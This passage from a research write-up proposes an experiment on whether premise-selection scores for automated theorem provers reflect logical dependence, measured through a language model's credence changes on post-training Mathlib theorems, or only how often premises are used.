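Researchers have mostly judged selectors by recall and by the number of proofs they lead to, and neither involves credence. When Alama, Mamane and Urban removed library results in Mizar, they kept the written proof fixed, so they could not tell whether a prover would find a different proof. A direct test would compare the relevance score, the change in a model's credence, and the effect of forbidding the premise for the same pairs of statements.

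The statements should be ones whose truth or falsity the model didn't learn in training. Theorems added to Mathlib after the model's training ended would be suitable, as would edited versions of them that Lean can disprove. About 500 pairs of each of the following kinds would be enough. The last two columns give each view's predictions.

| Kind of pair | If scores measure dependence | If scores measure only use |
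|---|---|---|
| Target and a premise from its stored proof | score rises with the size of the credence change | high score, whatever the credence change |
| Two consequences of one uncertain hypothesis | high score | low score, despite a large credence change |
| Target and a popular, familiar fact | low score | high score, despite no credence change |
| Two statements on unrelated subjects | low score | low score |

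The measurements would go as follows:

1. **Relevance.** Compute the score of each pair in both orders, and subtract the constant c(t) so that scores for different targets are comparable. Record the similarity of the wording and the popularity of the premise as well, since either might explain a correlation.
2. **Credence.** Ask a language model for its credence in A and in B. In separate conversations, tell it that A is true, or that A is false, and ask about B again. Use several wordings and average the answers.
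3. **Coherence.** Check that the credence in B equals P(A) P(B | A) + P(not A) P(B | not A). In the example with h, with b as A and a as B, this is 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a model's answers are far from satisfying this equation, they are not credences in a useful sense.
4. **Accuracy.** Where the model has received the true answer about A, check whether its credence in B moved towards the truth. Otherwise the experiment might only show that a selector and a language model share the same habits.
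5. **Usefulness.** Let a prover attempt each target 32 times with the premise and 32 times without it, under the same time limit. When the premise is forbidden, also forbid duplicates and any result from which it follows in one step.

The statements about x + 1, x + 2 and x + 6 would make a good control because mathematicians can calculate how credence in each should change. If a model's credence in all three rises when it is told that x is prime, the change reflects their shared subject rather than the mathematics.

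The main result would be the correlation between the relevance score and the size of the credence change, after controlling for wording and popularity. With 500 pairs, chance would produce correlations of around 0.045, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be easy to distinguish from chance. The prover runs are noisier. The difference in success rate between two sets of 32 attempts has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points for a single pair, but only about half a point when averaged over 500 pairs.

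Pairs of results that both follow from one hypothesis are the most informative, because use and dependence differ in them. If the scores for these pairs rise with the change in credence, and popular facts score low, selectors have learned something about dependence that was not in their training data. If the scores predict only the effect of forbidding a premise, they measure usefulness to a prover. A selector could fail both tests and still have high recall, in which case its scores would mainly reflect which results authors tend to cite.
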